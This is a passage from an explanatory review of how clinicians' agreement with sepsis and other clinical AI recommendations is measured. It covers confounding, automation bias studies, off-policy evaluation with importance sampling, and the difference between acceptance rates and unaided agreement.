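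In *Inter-clinician diagnostic agreement of shock etiology* (2026), Janczewski, Hu and colleagues examined clinicians' notes on 7,302 intensive care patients with shock at nine American hospitals. They recorded which of nine causes each note mentioned, then calculated how similar a patient's notes were on each day. Identical lists scored 1. If one clinician wrote only "septic" and another wrote "septic" and "cardiogenic" (caused by the heart), the score was 1/√2, or about 0.71. For 18.2 percent of patients, the notes never fully agreed on any day from the onset of shock through day four.

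These patients were sicker than the others. About 12 percent had the highest scores for organ failure, compared with 8 percent of the other patients, and they more often had many other illnesses. They also died in hospital more often (41.5 percent compared with 27.6 percent), although this does not establish that the disagreement contributed to their deaths. The measure can overstate disagreement, because a clinician who simply left out a second cause would appear to disagree. It can also miss disagreement, because a single day of full agreement was enough to put a patient in the other group.

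Clinicians may also vary more in their use of fluid than of vasopressors. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models to predict clinicians' doses from the condition of 33,779 patients. The models predicted fluid doses much less well than vasopressor doses. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because vasopressor doses are more often zero, which makes them easier to guess, or because the amount of fluid depends more on the individual clinician. The models also handled the wide range of fluid doses poorly, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves.

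### Information missing from the record

Clinicians can appear to disagree when they are treating different kinds of patients. Suppose the software assigns 100 patients to the same state, although 50 are in shock and 50 are not. Every clinician would give a vasopressor to the patients in shock and not to the others, so the records for that state show a 50–50 split. A single recommendation for the state can match at most half of the decisions, even though the clinicians agree about every patient.

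Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When they grouped patients into states by ordinary similarity in their data, patients with and without shock often ended up in the same state, and clinicians gave them quite different vasopressor doses. When they regrouped the patients, giving more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, the doses within each state became more alike. Much of the apparent variation among clinicians before regrouping was probably a reasonable response to differences between patients in the same state.

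Grouping sicker and healthier patients into the same state can also distort the software's recommendations. Healthier patients survive more often and receive less treatment, so the software may learn that treating less leads to survival. Clinicians who then treat the sicker patients more aggressively will have good reason for disagreeing with it.

The software's data leave out some of the information that matters most. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, trained a program on the records of 18,472 patients with sepsis, 1,828 of whom died. As patients approached death, the program consistently recommended vasopressors. Clinicians gave them about 40 percent of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours of life. The researchers got similar results when they changed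 the training method.

Nanayakkara and colleagues do not conclude that the clinicians treated these patients badly. Families often decide, after talking with the physician, to stop extraordinary measures. The records did not include these decisions, and the program's rewards favoured survival regardless of them. The clinicians and the program therefore had different goals for some patients.

Researchers can exclude some of these cases, as Sivaraman and colleagues did with patients whose doctors had ordered comfort care only. Agreement near the end of life may differ considerably between studies that include such patients and studies that exclude them.

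### Rare states

Developers can make states more uniform by dividing patients into smaller groups, but each group then contains fewer decisions. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 transitions (steps from one 4-hour period to the next). With 200 states and 30 possible actions, that is an average of about 56 transitions for each of the 6,000 combinations. The actual counts varied widely, and clinicians never took some of the actions in some of the states. Zhang and colleagues used only 33 groups, which ranged in size from 13 to 117,730 decision points.

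A small group can produce an impressive agreement rate by chance. If clinicians match the software in six of eight decisions, the rate is 75 percent. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of decisions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 8, the interval runs from about 41 to 93 percent. With 600 matches in 800 decisions, the rate is still 75 percent, but the interval narrows to between 72 and 78 percent.

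Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The formula assumes the decisions are independent, but all eight might come from two patients whose physicians left the same infusion running overnight. The eight decisions would then contain little more information than two.

Chance can also make agreement appear to differ between states when it does not. Suppose the true agreement rate is 75 percent in each of 750 states, and a researcher has eight decisions from each. About 75 states would show perfect agreement, and about 85 would show 50 percent or less. A researcher who picked out these extremes could easily invent explanations for them. Combining similar states would give steadier rates, but might again mix patients who need different treatment.

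The AI Clinician's recommendations matched at most 5 percent of clinicians' decisions in 237 of its 750 patient states. Komorowski and colleagues described the remaining states as more than two-thirds "of the time", but that figure counts states rather than decisions. The low agreement in the 237 states would lower the overall rate substantially only if patients were often in them.

The 5 percent threshold is also a poor measure of how much evidence supports a recommendation, because 5 percent is 50 examples in a state with 1,000 decisions but only two in a state with 40.

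Nanayakkara and colleagues measured this uncertainty by training 25 copies of their program on different samples of patients and comparing the estimates. For patients the program had not seen in training, the estimates were three to four times as uncertain for those who died as for those who survived. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of near-death states in the data and partly to the many ways patients with sepsis can deteriorate. For stable patients, the program's estimated values for different treatments were close together, because it could correct a poor choice an hour later. A mismatch may therefore matter little for a stable patient and a great deal for a dying one, but an agreement rate counts both equally.

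Their program also let users decide how closely its recommendations should follow clinicians' habits. It scored each action as follows:

score = β × value + (1 − β) × clinician probability − λ × uncertainty

The value is the program's estimate of how good the action is, rescaled so that the values of all actions add up to 1. The clinician probability is how likely a clinician would be to choose that action, and the user sets β and λ. Suppose norepinephrine has a value of 0.4 and a clinician probability of 0.2, while fluid has a value of 0.3 and a clinician probability of 0.7. Leaving uncertainty aside, the program recommends norepinephrine if β is 1. If β is 0.5, norepinephrine scores 0.3 and fluid scores 0.5, so the program recommends fluid. Agreement will usually rise as β falls, even though neither the clinicians nor the evidence about the treatments has changed.

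### Complex cases in the records of 6,928 patients

Before their randomised experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues ran their sepsis software on the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. Its options were four levels of fluid volume (including diuretics) and three of vasopressors. Its recommendations matched the original clinicians' choices in 67.6 percent of decisions for fluid volume and 90.5 percent for vasopressors.

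The share that matched on both drugs must lie between 58.1 percent, if the two kinds of mismatch never occurred together, and 67.6 percent, if every fluid match was also a vasopressor match.

Sivaraman and colleagues also examined four overlapping groups of complex patients:

- **Abnormal values:** abnormal results in at least five of eight categories, such as kidney function and blood count.
- **High SOFA:** a score of at least 10 on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing.
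- **Many options:** at least four treatments that the software identified as plausible.
- **Varying options:** plausible treatments that differed widely from each other.

A patient belonged to a group if the description fitted at least 20 percent of that patient's 4-hour periods. The last column of the table compares the estimated value of following the software with that of following the original clinicians. A positive number means the estimated value was higher for the software.

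| Group | Patients | Fluid agreement | Vasopressor agreement | Difference in estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 6,928 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 2.97 |
| Abnormal values | 1,465 | 64.0% | 84.1% | −2.98 |
| High SOFA | 1,819 | 67.1% | 83.6% | 2.37 |
| Many options | 1,104 | 58.6% | 74.6% | −1.70 |
| Varying options | 2,767 | 61.0% | 81.8% | −1.43 |

Agreement was lower in all four complex groups than among patients overall. The largest difference was in vasopressor agreement for patients with many options, which was almost 16 percentage points lower. Agreement on both drugs in this group must lie between 33.2 and 58.6 percent.

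The group's definition partly explains this drop. The software drew its options from similar past patients, so patients with many options were likely to be of a kind that clinicians had treated in many different ways, and no software could match all of those clinicians. The abnormal-values and high-SOFA groups don't have this problem, because their definitions don't depend on the software.

Agreement during complex periods was probably lower than the table suggests, because patients in these groups also had easier periods. If the patients with many options had them in only 30 percent of their periods, and vasopressor agreement was 90.5 percent in the rest, agreement in the complex periods would have to be about 38 percent to produce the group's average of 74.6 percent.

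The differences in estimated value concern the quality of the advice. The researchers calculated them from old records with a method that has serious weaknesses. Overall, following the software appeared better than following the clinicians. This advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal values and for those with varying options, and both drops relative to other patients were statistically significant (p = 0.026 for each). The drop for patients with many options was similar in size but not significant (p = 0.09). In all three groups, the estimates were too uncertain to conclude that the software was worse than the clinicians.

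Vasopressor agreement fell about as much for patients with high SOFA scores as for patients with abnormal values, even though the estimated quality of the advice differed greatly between the two groups. The estimated advantage vanished for patients with abnormal values, but for those with high SOFA scores it was close to that for other patients. The result also suggests that severe illness and complexity are different problems. A very sick patient may obviously need a vasopressor, while a less sick patient with a weak heart and damaged kidneys may be much harder to treat.

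### Advice to treat and advice to hold back

The patient's condition also affects which action the software recommends, and clinicians may respond differently to different kinds of advice. In a 2025 experiment, Ryan, Yang and colleagues asked 420 American primary care physicians about a fictional patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*). Physicians first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral. They then saw an AI recommendation to treat (by prescribing or referring) or not to treat, and made a final decision. The table gives the share whose final decision differed from their first judgment.

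| First judgment | AI advised treating | AI advised not treating |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate | 4.6% | 21.6% |
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% | 18.2% |

When the AI contradicted physicians, two-thirds switched if it advised treating, but only about a fifth switched if it advised not treating. Some physicians changed their answer even when the AI agreed with them, including 18.2 percent of those who had judged the patient a poor candidate. This may be because the two questions differed, and a physician can doubt that someone is a good candidate but still refer them.

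The asymmetry remains after allowing for these other changes. Among physicians who first judged the patient a poor candidate, advice to treat raised the share who changed their judgment by about 48 percentage points compared with advice not to treat. Among those who first judged the patient a good candidate, advice not to treat raised that share by about 17 points compared with advice to treat. The first estimate is much less certain, probably because few physicians first judged the patient a poor candidate.

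Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may fear liability if they decline an action the software explicitly recommended. The treatments in the experiment were also fairly low-risk, so agreeing to them may have seemed the safer choice. Physicians might be less willing to follow advice to start a vasopressor.

Because of this asymmetry, a switching rate depends on what the software tends to recommend. Suppose physicians always switch at the rates in this experiment. If 80 percent of the recommendations that contradict them are to treat, they will switch in about 58 percent of disagreements. If only 20 percent are to treat, they will switch in about 31 percent. Sepsis software that recommends treatment more often as patients deteriorate could therefore have a higher switching rate for sicker patients, even if their physicians don't trust it any more.

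Clinicians also report more confidence after positive findings than after negative ones. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 clinicians at two Danish emergency departments that used software to detect fractures on X-rays. When the software found a fracture, 54 said they felt more confident in their assessment, while 32 said they felt more confident in ruling one out when it found nothing.

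The researchers were surprised, because developers usually design such software to risk false alarms rather than miss fractures. Suppose 25 of 100 patients have a fracture, and the software detects 23 of them but also marks 15 of the 75 patients without one. Its positive findings would be right 61 percent of the time (23 of 38) and its negative ones 97 percent of the time (60 of 62). Clinicians may nevertheless find a positive result more convincing because the software draws a red box around the suspected fracture, which they can check for themselves, while a negative result gives them no particular spot to check. The survey measured confidence rather than decisions, so it does not establish that clinicians agreed with positive findings more often.

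Trust can also vary with the type of decision without a visible change in behaviour. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, analysed the attitudes of the same 420 primary care physicians. Those deciding about an antidepressant trusted the AI somewhat less to give consistent recommendations than those deciding about a referral, and said they relied more on their own examination. Yet Ryan and colleagues had found that the type of decision made no difference to how physicians responded to the advice. The differences in attitude were small (about a fifth of a point on a 5-point scale) and came from exploratory analyses, so they may not replicate. If they do, a researcher who looked only at the physicians' decisions would have missed them.

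## Whether agreement shows that the advice was good

Agreement varies with the patient, the hospital and the kind of advice, but this variation doesn't show whether clinicians were right to agree. To judge that, a researcher has to know both whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
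| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

An agreement rate adds up the "follows" column and ignores the difference between its two rows. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two clinicians use it:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
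| Second clinician | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90% |

The first clinician makes no mistakes and the second makes 20. In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is right, *f* the share of right advice that a clinician follows, and *g* the share of wrong advice that the clinician follows, then

A = p × f + (1 − p) × g

If *p* and the agreement rate *A* are both 0.90, *g* can be anything from 0 to 1. So knowing the software's exact accuracy and the agreement rate is not enough to tell how many of the software's errors the clinician caught.

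The more accurate the software is, the harder it is to tell from agreement rates whether clinicians are catching its errors. If it is right in 99 of 100 cases, a clinician who follows all the good advice and rejects every error has an agreement rate of 99 percent, one point lower than a clinician who accepts everything.

The agreement rate can also rise without clinicians getting better at telling good advice from bad. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 84 percent of correct recommendations and 50 percent of wrong ones, and the overall agreement rate was 66 percent. At the same acceptance rates, a program that was right 90 percent of the time would have had an agreement rate of about 81 percent.

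### What unaided agreement can say about quality

Agreement can be some evidence of quality if clinicians have not seen the advice. Suppose a decision has two options, clinicians choose the right one 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the software's. They will match when both are right or both are wrong:

A = 0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

An agreement rate of 74 percent would then imply that the software is right 90 percent of the time.

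In sepsis, nobody knows how often clinicians are right, and their mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the software's. Software that learns from clinicians' records can learn their errors too. High agreement is also limited as evidence that the advice was good. If clinicians are right 80 percent of the time and each case has one right answer, a program that never made a mistake would agree with them 80 percent of the time, and any higher agreement must include some shared mistakes.

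Once clinicians have seen the advice, even this limited inference fails, because the advice may have caused the match.

### Agreement with wrong advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, cite several earlier studies, including Jacobs et al. (2021), as evidence that people correct too few of an AI system's mistakes. They then tested whether physicians would correct such mistakes when they could see the evidence.

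In two online experiments, physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. They read that an AI system had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. In fact the drug had the same effect on everyone, so the labels were worthless. Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

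In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered either way. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
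| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

If agreement means treating a "highly sensitive" patient or withholding the drug from a "lowly sensitive" one, the physicians agreed with the AI in about 67 percent of decisions in the first experiment and 71 percent in the second. A physician in the first experiment who realised that the drug helped everyone equally would have treated all 60 patients and so provided better care, but would have agreed with the AI only 50 percent of the time.

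The labels also produced misleading evidence. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65 percent of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, only because more of them received the drug. A physician who compared recovery rates by label would conclude that the AI was right.

Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who thought more highly of AI to follow the labels more closely. Only the first experiment measured these opinions, and neither physicians' general attitudes toward AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability clearly predicted how they treated patients. If these ratings capture trust at all, a researcher could not have inferred it from physicians' agreement with the labels.

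The task was artificial. Physicians had no medical history, test results or prior knowledge of the disease to compare with the label. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and they could reasonably have assumed that it had. Learning from the outcomes was also difficult, because a typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and recovery rates in groups that small often differ by ten points or more by chance. But chance would not shift the ratings of 105 physicians in the same direction.

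Physicians may do better when they can draw on their own knowledge. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more often. However, the physicians in the agentic AI study often preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

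### Corrections and new mistakes in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used real tissue images and a working AI program that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with the program's estimate on the screen.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts switched to the program's side of that threshold. A switching rate would count all 67 the same way, although 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

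Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, in line with the 6 to 11 percent in earlier medical studies. The denominator includes every estimate made with AI, even those for which the program was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The share of experts who gave up a right answer when they faced wrong advice must therefore be higher than 7 percent. But the program may not have caused all 38 switches. An expert who first says 23 percent may say 27 percent two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI.

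The mean error of the experts' estimates nevertheless fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. The program could make the estimates more accurate on average and still move some of them to the wrong side of the threshold.

The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had a weight of 0.44. Averaging two estimates usually improves accuracy if their errors differ, so this weighting isn't necessarily a bias. More worryingly, experts also moved toward the program's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better. Their reliance on the program varied with the quality of its estimates, which Lee and See call resolution when they discuss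 trust, but it didn't vary enough.

There were 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without it, but the average error in these cases was higher with the limit, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. With so few cases, this is only suggestive evidence that time pressure made harmful switches worse.

### Better survival where doses matched

Researchers cannot insert advice they know is wrong into the records of real sepsis patients, so developers have compared outcomes instead. They argue that if patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the software would have recommended, the recommendations must be good.

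In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used agreement to argue that an algorithm's advice was good, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In the test records, the vasopressor dose was very close to the AI Clinician's 58 percent of the time, and the fluid dose 36 percent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendation, and it rose as doses went further above or below it. Imperial College London told the public in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that a patient had "a reduced chance of survival" when the doctor's decision differed from the software's. Many readers would take this to mean that departing from the software's advice had harmed the patient.

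Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with their own program and went further, writing in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the pattern "demonstrates the validity of our model".

Confounding is a simpler explanation for the pattern. A third factor, such as how ill the patient is, affects both agreement and survival. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are stable and 200 are complex. The risk of death is 5 percent for stable patients and 40 percent for complex ones, whatever the doctor does. Doctors agree with the software for 90 percent of stable patients and 40 percent of complex ones.

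| | Stable patients | Complex patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched | 720 | 80 | 68 | 8.5% |
| Treatment differed | 80 | 120 | 52 | 26% |

Mortality is three times as high where the doctor and software differed, even though following the software would not have saved anyone.

The 2018 results give good reason to suspect something similar. Clinicians in the test records gave vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and the AI Clinician recommended them 30 percent of the time. Even if those periods never overlapped, neither chose the drug in the remaining 53 percent, so at least 53 of the 58 percentage points of vasopressor agreement were agreement to give none. Patients who don't need a vasopressor are generally less ill, so their lower mortality is weak evidence that the software recommended good doses for everyone else.

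A program that never recommended a vasopressor could also appear to pass this test. The gap between its advice and the actual dose would equal the dose, and doctors give the largest doses to the patients most likely to die, so mortality could rise with the gap.

### Adjusting for illness

Researchers can try to remove confounding by comparing patients who were about equally ill. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, for a program they had trained on sepsis patients' records. They calculated the average distance between each patient's actual doses and the recommended ones, then used regression to adjust for age, organ failure, other illnesses, lactate (a sign of poor blood flow), shock and mechanical ventilation.

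The odds of death were about 62 percent higher for each standard deviation of extra distance between a patient's dose and the program's advice (the regression coefficient was 0.48, and e^0.48 is about 1.62). Patients whose doses were closer to the advice also spent more days alive and without organ support. The researchers found similar but weaker patterns in records from Amsterdam.

When the analysis was repeated with a policy that chose treatments at random, the associations were only weak or inconsistent. This makes it unlikely that just any set of recommendations would have produced the original result. But it does not rule out confounding, because random advice does not vary with the patient's condition. A policy that gives little treatment to healthier patients and more to sicker ones will tend to match routine care in easy cases, whether or not its advice is good in hard cases. A crude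 rule based only on blood pressure would have been a stricter test.

Two other programs, trained to pursue different goals, had almost the same coefficient for death (about 0.50). All three may have learned something useful, but illness that the adjustment missed could also have affected all three coefficients in much the same way. The adjustment used the patient's condition at the start, while the distance was calculated over up to three days of treatment. A patient who unexpectedly deteriorated on the second day would probably receive unusually high doses and be more likely to die.

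Some of the other outcomes overlap with the measure of disagreement. Tan and colleagues report that patients whose treatment departed further from the advice received more fluid and vasopressor. If a program usually recommends low doses, most departures from its advice are higher doses, so this result partly follows from how disagreement is measured. The count of days without organ support has the same problem because vasopressors count as organ support.

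Tan and colleagues say that their results are associations rather than causal effects. They treat the results as evidence that a policy is in line with good clinical outcomes, not that it is the best policy.

### The vasopressin study

Kalimouttou and colleagues made a more careful version of the outcome argument in their study of when to add vasopressin. In 10,217 patients from three outside datasets, their model recommended the drug for 87 percent, while clinicians gave it to 31 percent. For every hour of treatment, the researchers recorded whether the clinician's decision matched the model's recommendation. Matching decisions were associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

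The researchers used inverse probability weighting to adjust for the patient's changing condition. This method gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for their condition. In the weighted data, treatment should no longer depend on how ill the patient was, so far as the records capture it. They also tested whether matching the algorithm's recommendation was related to whether a death fell in an odd or even hour, which it could not plausibly affect, and found no clear association.

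The main result was also sensitive to other choices in the analysis. When the researchers reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which gave distant rewards less weight, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant when they divided treatment into two-hour periods or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. When they accounted for differences between hospitals and intensive care units in the largest dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

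They estimated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. This figure, the E-value, was 1.46. For an outcome as common as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which here is 0.90. Its inverse is RR = 1.11, and

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

An unrecorded factor that was 1.46 times as common among patients whose treatment matched the algorithm's recommendation, and that improved survival by a similar ratio, could explain the whole association. For the upper end of the confidence interval, the ratio is about 1.27, so a weaker factor would be enough to remove statistical significance.

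Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that the data did not include antibiotics, bacterial cultures or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. An alert team might start the right antibiotic promptly and also add vasopressin early. The patient might then survive because of the antibiotic, but in the data the survival would appear to result from following the model's rule.

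Murray and colleagues also found the size of the benefit surprising. Across randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by only about 5 percent, with an interval from a 13 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. They add that the choice of patients and timing may matter, so the model could still be useful. The recent trial of earlier vasopressin found no reduction in deaths, which is another reason for caution. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, commenting on a different observational study, concluded that the severity of shock affects outcomes more than any time cutoff does. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians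 do.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Developers also use agreement in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would have fared under one policy from records of patients treated under another. For sepsis software, the other policy is what clinicians actually did.

A common method is weighted importance sampling. For each decision in a patient's record, the researcher divides the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded action by the probability that clinicians would have chosen it. If the software would give norepinephrine 80 percent of the time in a certain state and clinicians give it 20 percent of the time, a patient who received it gets a ratio of 4. One who received fluid instead gets 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the ratios for all of a patient's decisions gives that patient's weight, *w*. The estimated value of the policy is the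 weighted average of the patients' outcomes, *G*:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Patients whose treatment resembled the software's advice therefore get more weight. If the software recommends only one action at each decision, a single mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero and removes that patient from the estimate. The table shows how quickly the estimate loses patients over a three-day stay with 18 decisions, assuming each decision has the same independent chance of a match.

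| Agreement on each decision | Patients who match on all 18, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3,972 |
| 90% | 1,501 |
| 70% | 16 |
| 50% | Fewer than 1 |

Developers can reduce this problem by letting the policy assign some probability to every action. They can also cap the ratios. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study, limits each ratio to 10. A cap prevents a single decision from dominating the estimate, but the estimate then no longer exactly describes the policy that the developers wanted to test.

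The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If their weights are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it falls to about 1.06, because the first patient has 97% of the total weight.

In this way, a very large database can yield a very small effective sample. Pérez-Roig and colleagues (2026) reported effective sample sizes of 50.1 and 4.0 from a cohort of 36,872 stays. An estimate based on the equivalent of four patients could change completely if one more of them had died. The equivalent of 50 patients is much better, but would still be a small trial. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21 percent. The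 study cites 10 percent as a common minimum.

High agreement helps offline policy evaluation because it leaves more patients to estimate from. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe found in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* that importance sampling is less reliable when a learned policy differs greatly from clinical practice. But this agreement is not evidence of trust, because the clinicians made their decisions without seeing the algorithm's recommendations.

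Agreement with clinicians doesn't show that the advice was good. A policy identical to the clinicians' own has an importance ratio of 1 for every decision, so it keeps the full sample. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), such a policy had an effective sample size of 500 out of 500, which the paper describes as an identity and not a validation. Software that copies clinicians is the easiest to evaluate but has the least to offer them. Clinicians seldom followed the advice that might improve care, so the records contain the least evidence about it.

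The effective sample size is a limited sign of an estimate's reliability. Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that researchers overinterpret it, because it is an approximation and may not reflect the estimate's actual error. A large value also doesn't correct for confounding. The weights account only for the recorded reasons for treatment, so if doctors gave norepinephrine early because a patient looked worse than the numbers suggested, the estimate will still be wrong.

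These problems make large estimated benefits hard to believe. Using this method, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for clinicians. If the discount is ignored, these values correspond to survival of about 92 percent and 78 percent, a difference that would prevent nearly two-thirds of deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated a value 31 points higher for their model than for clinicians (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients they had set aside from the hospitals used for training, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129).

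The choice of evaluation method can reverse the ranking of treatment policies. *Position* (2024), a critical assessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. Under some combinations of evaluation method and reward, policies that acted at random scored higher than policies learned from the data.

### Random assignment

A randomised trial avoids confounding because chance, rather than the patient's condition, determines which strategy applies. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial of when to start vasopressin. The trial assigns hospitals to start it either when other vasopressors reach a fairly low dose (equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute) or only when they reach four times that dose. Clinicians can still depart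 from the assigned strategy when they think a patient needs something else.

Those departures do not invalidate the comparison as long as researchers compare everyone assigned to one strategy with everyone assigned to the other. Comparing only the patients whose clinicians complied would bring back the confounding, because clinicians may well depart from the strategy for the patients who worry them most.

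A trial of sepsis software could likewise provide recommendations to some units and not others. Agreement rates would then help explain the result. Suppose the advice reduced mortality from 30 to 25 percent among patients whose treatment it changed, but it changed treatment for only one patient in ten. Overall mortality would fall only to 29.5 percent, a difference most trials would miss. If agreement was barely higher in the units that saw the advice, a finding of no benefit might mean only that the advice rarely changed what clinicians did.

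## What showing agreement statistics does to a decision

Software makers can display how often clinicians agree with sepsis advice, but not how accurate the advice is, because nobody knows the right answers. Physicians who see this agreement rate may change their decisions. What they can learn from it depends on which clinicians it counts.

### Two statistics that look alike

The software might recommend norepinephrine for the patient in the opening example and add "70 percent of clinicians agree" on the screen. This figure could be the unaided agreement for this patient state, meaning that 70 percent of clinicians gave norepinephrine to similar patients without any advice. It could also be an acceptance rate, meaning that 70 percent of clinicians who saw this recommendation accepted it.

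The share of clinicians who agree with a recommendation after seeing it can differ greatly from the share who would have chosen the same treatment on their own. If 70 percent agree with a recommendation to give norepinephrine, but only 40 percent would have given it without seeing the recommendation, a physician who takes the 70 percent for independent opinion will overestimate the support for norepinephrine.

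Physicians can learn what is usual, and whether colleagues are divided, from unaided agreement, which is how often clinicians chose the recommended treatment without seeing the recommendation. If 45 percent gave norepinephrine and 40 percent gave fluid, there is no consensus to depart from. Physicians can't learn from these percentages whether those patients did well, or whether their clinicians had reasons that don't apply to the current patient.

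A physician who sees an acceptance rate learns how colleagues respond to the software. An unusually low rate for one kind of recommendation could be a useful warning, for example if the software keeps reacting to faulty blood pressure readings. A high rate is weak support for the advice, because all the colleagues counted had seen the same recommendation, and some may have accepted it to save time or avoid blame. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, so a screen reporting the acceptance rate for those recommendations would have shown 50 percent.

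In the experiments on sepsis displays, clinicians saw only what others did without advice, so the effects of displaying an acceptance rate can only be inferred.

### The AI Clinician Explorer

For their 2023 think-aloud study, Sivaraman and colleagues built the AI Clinician Explorer. The full version of this program has two grids of the AI Clinician's 25 possible actions. One grid shows the estimated value of each action, and the other shows how often clinicians took it for patients in the same state. For one of the study's displays, the researchers combined this information in a bar chart of five actions. They ranked the actions by estimated value and coloured each bar by how often clinicians had chosen that action for similar patients.

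The colour was meant to show both how common an action was and how much data lay behind its estimated value. An estimate could rest on as few as six recorded decisions, the minimum the Explorer required. But an action may be rare because clinicians know it is harmful or because few have tried it, and the bar would have the same colour in both cases. The colour therefore doesn't show whether there is reason to avoid the action or only to doubt its estimated value.

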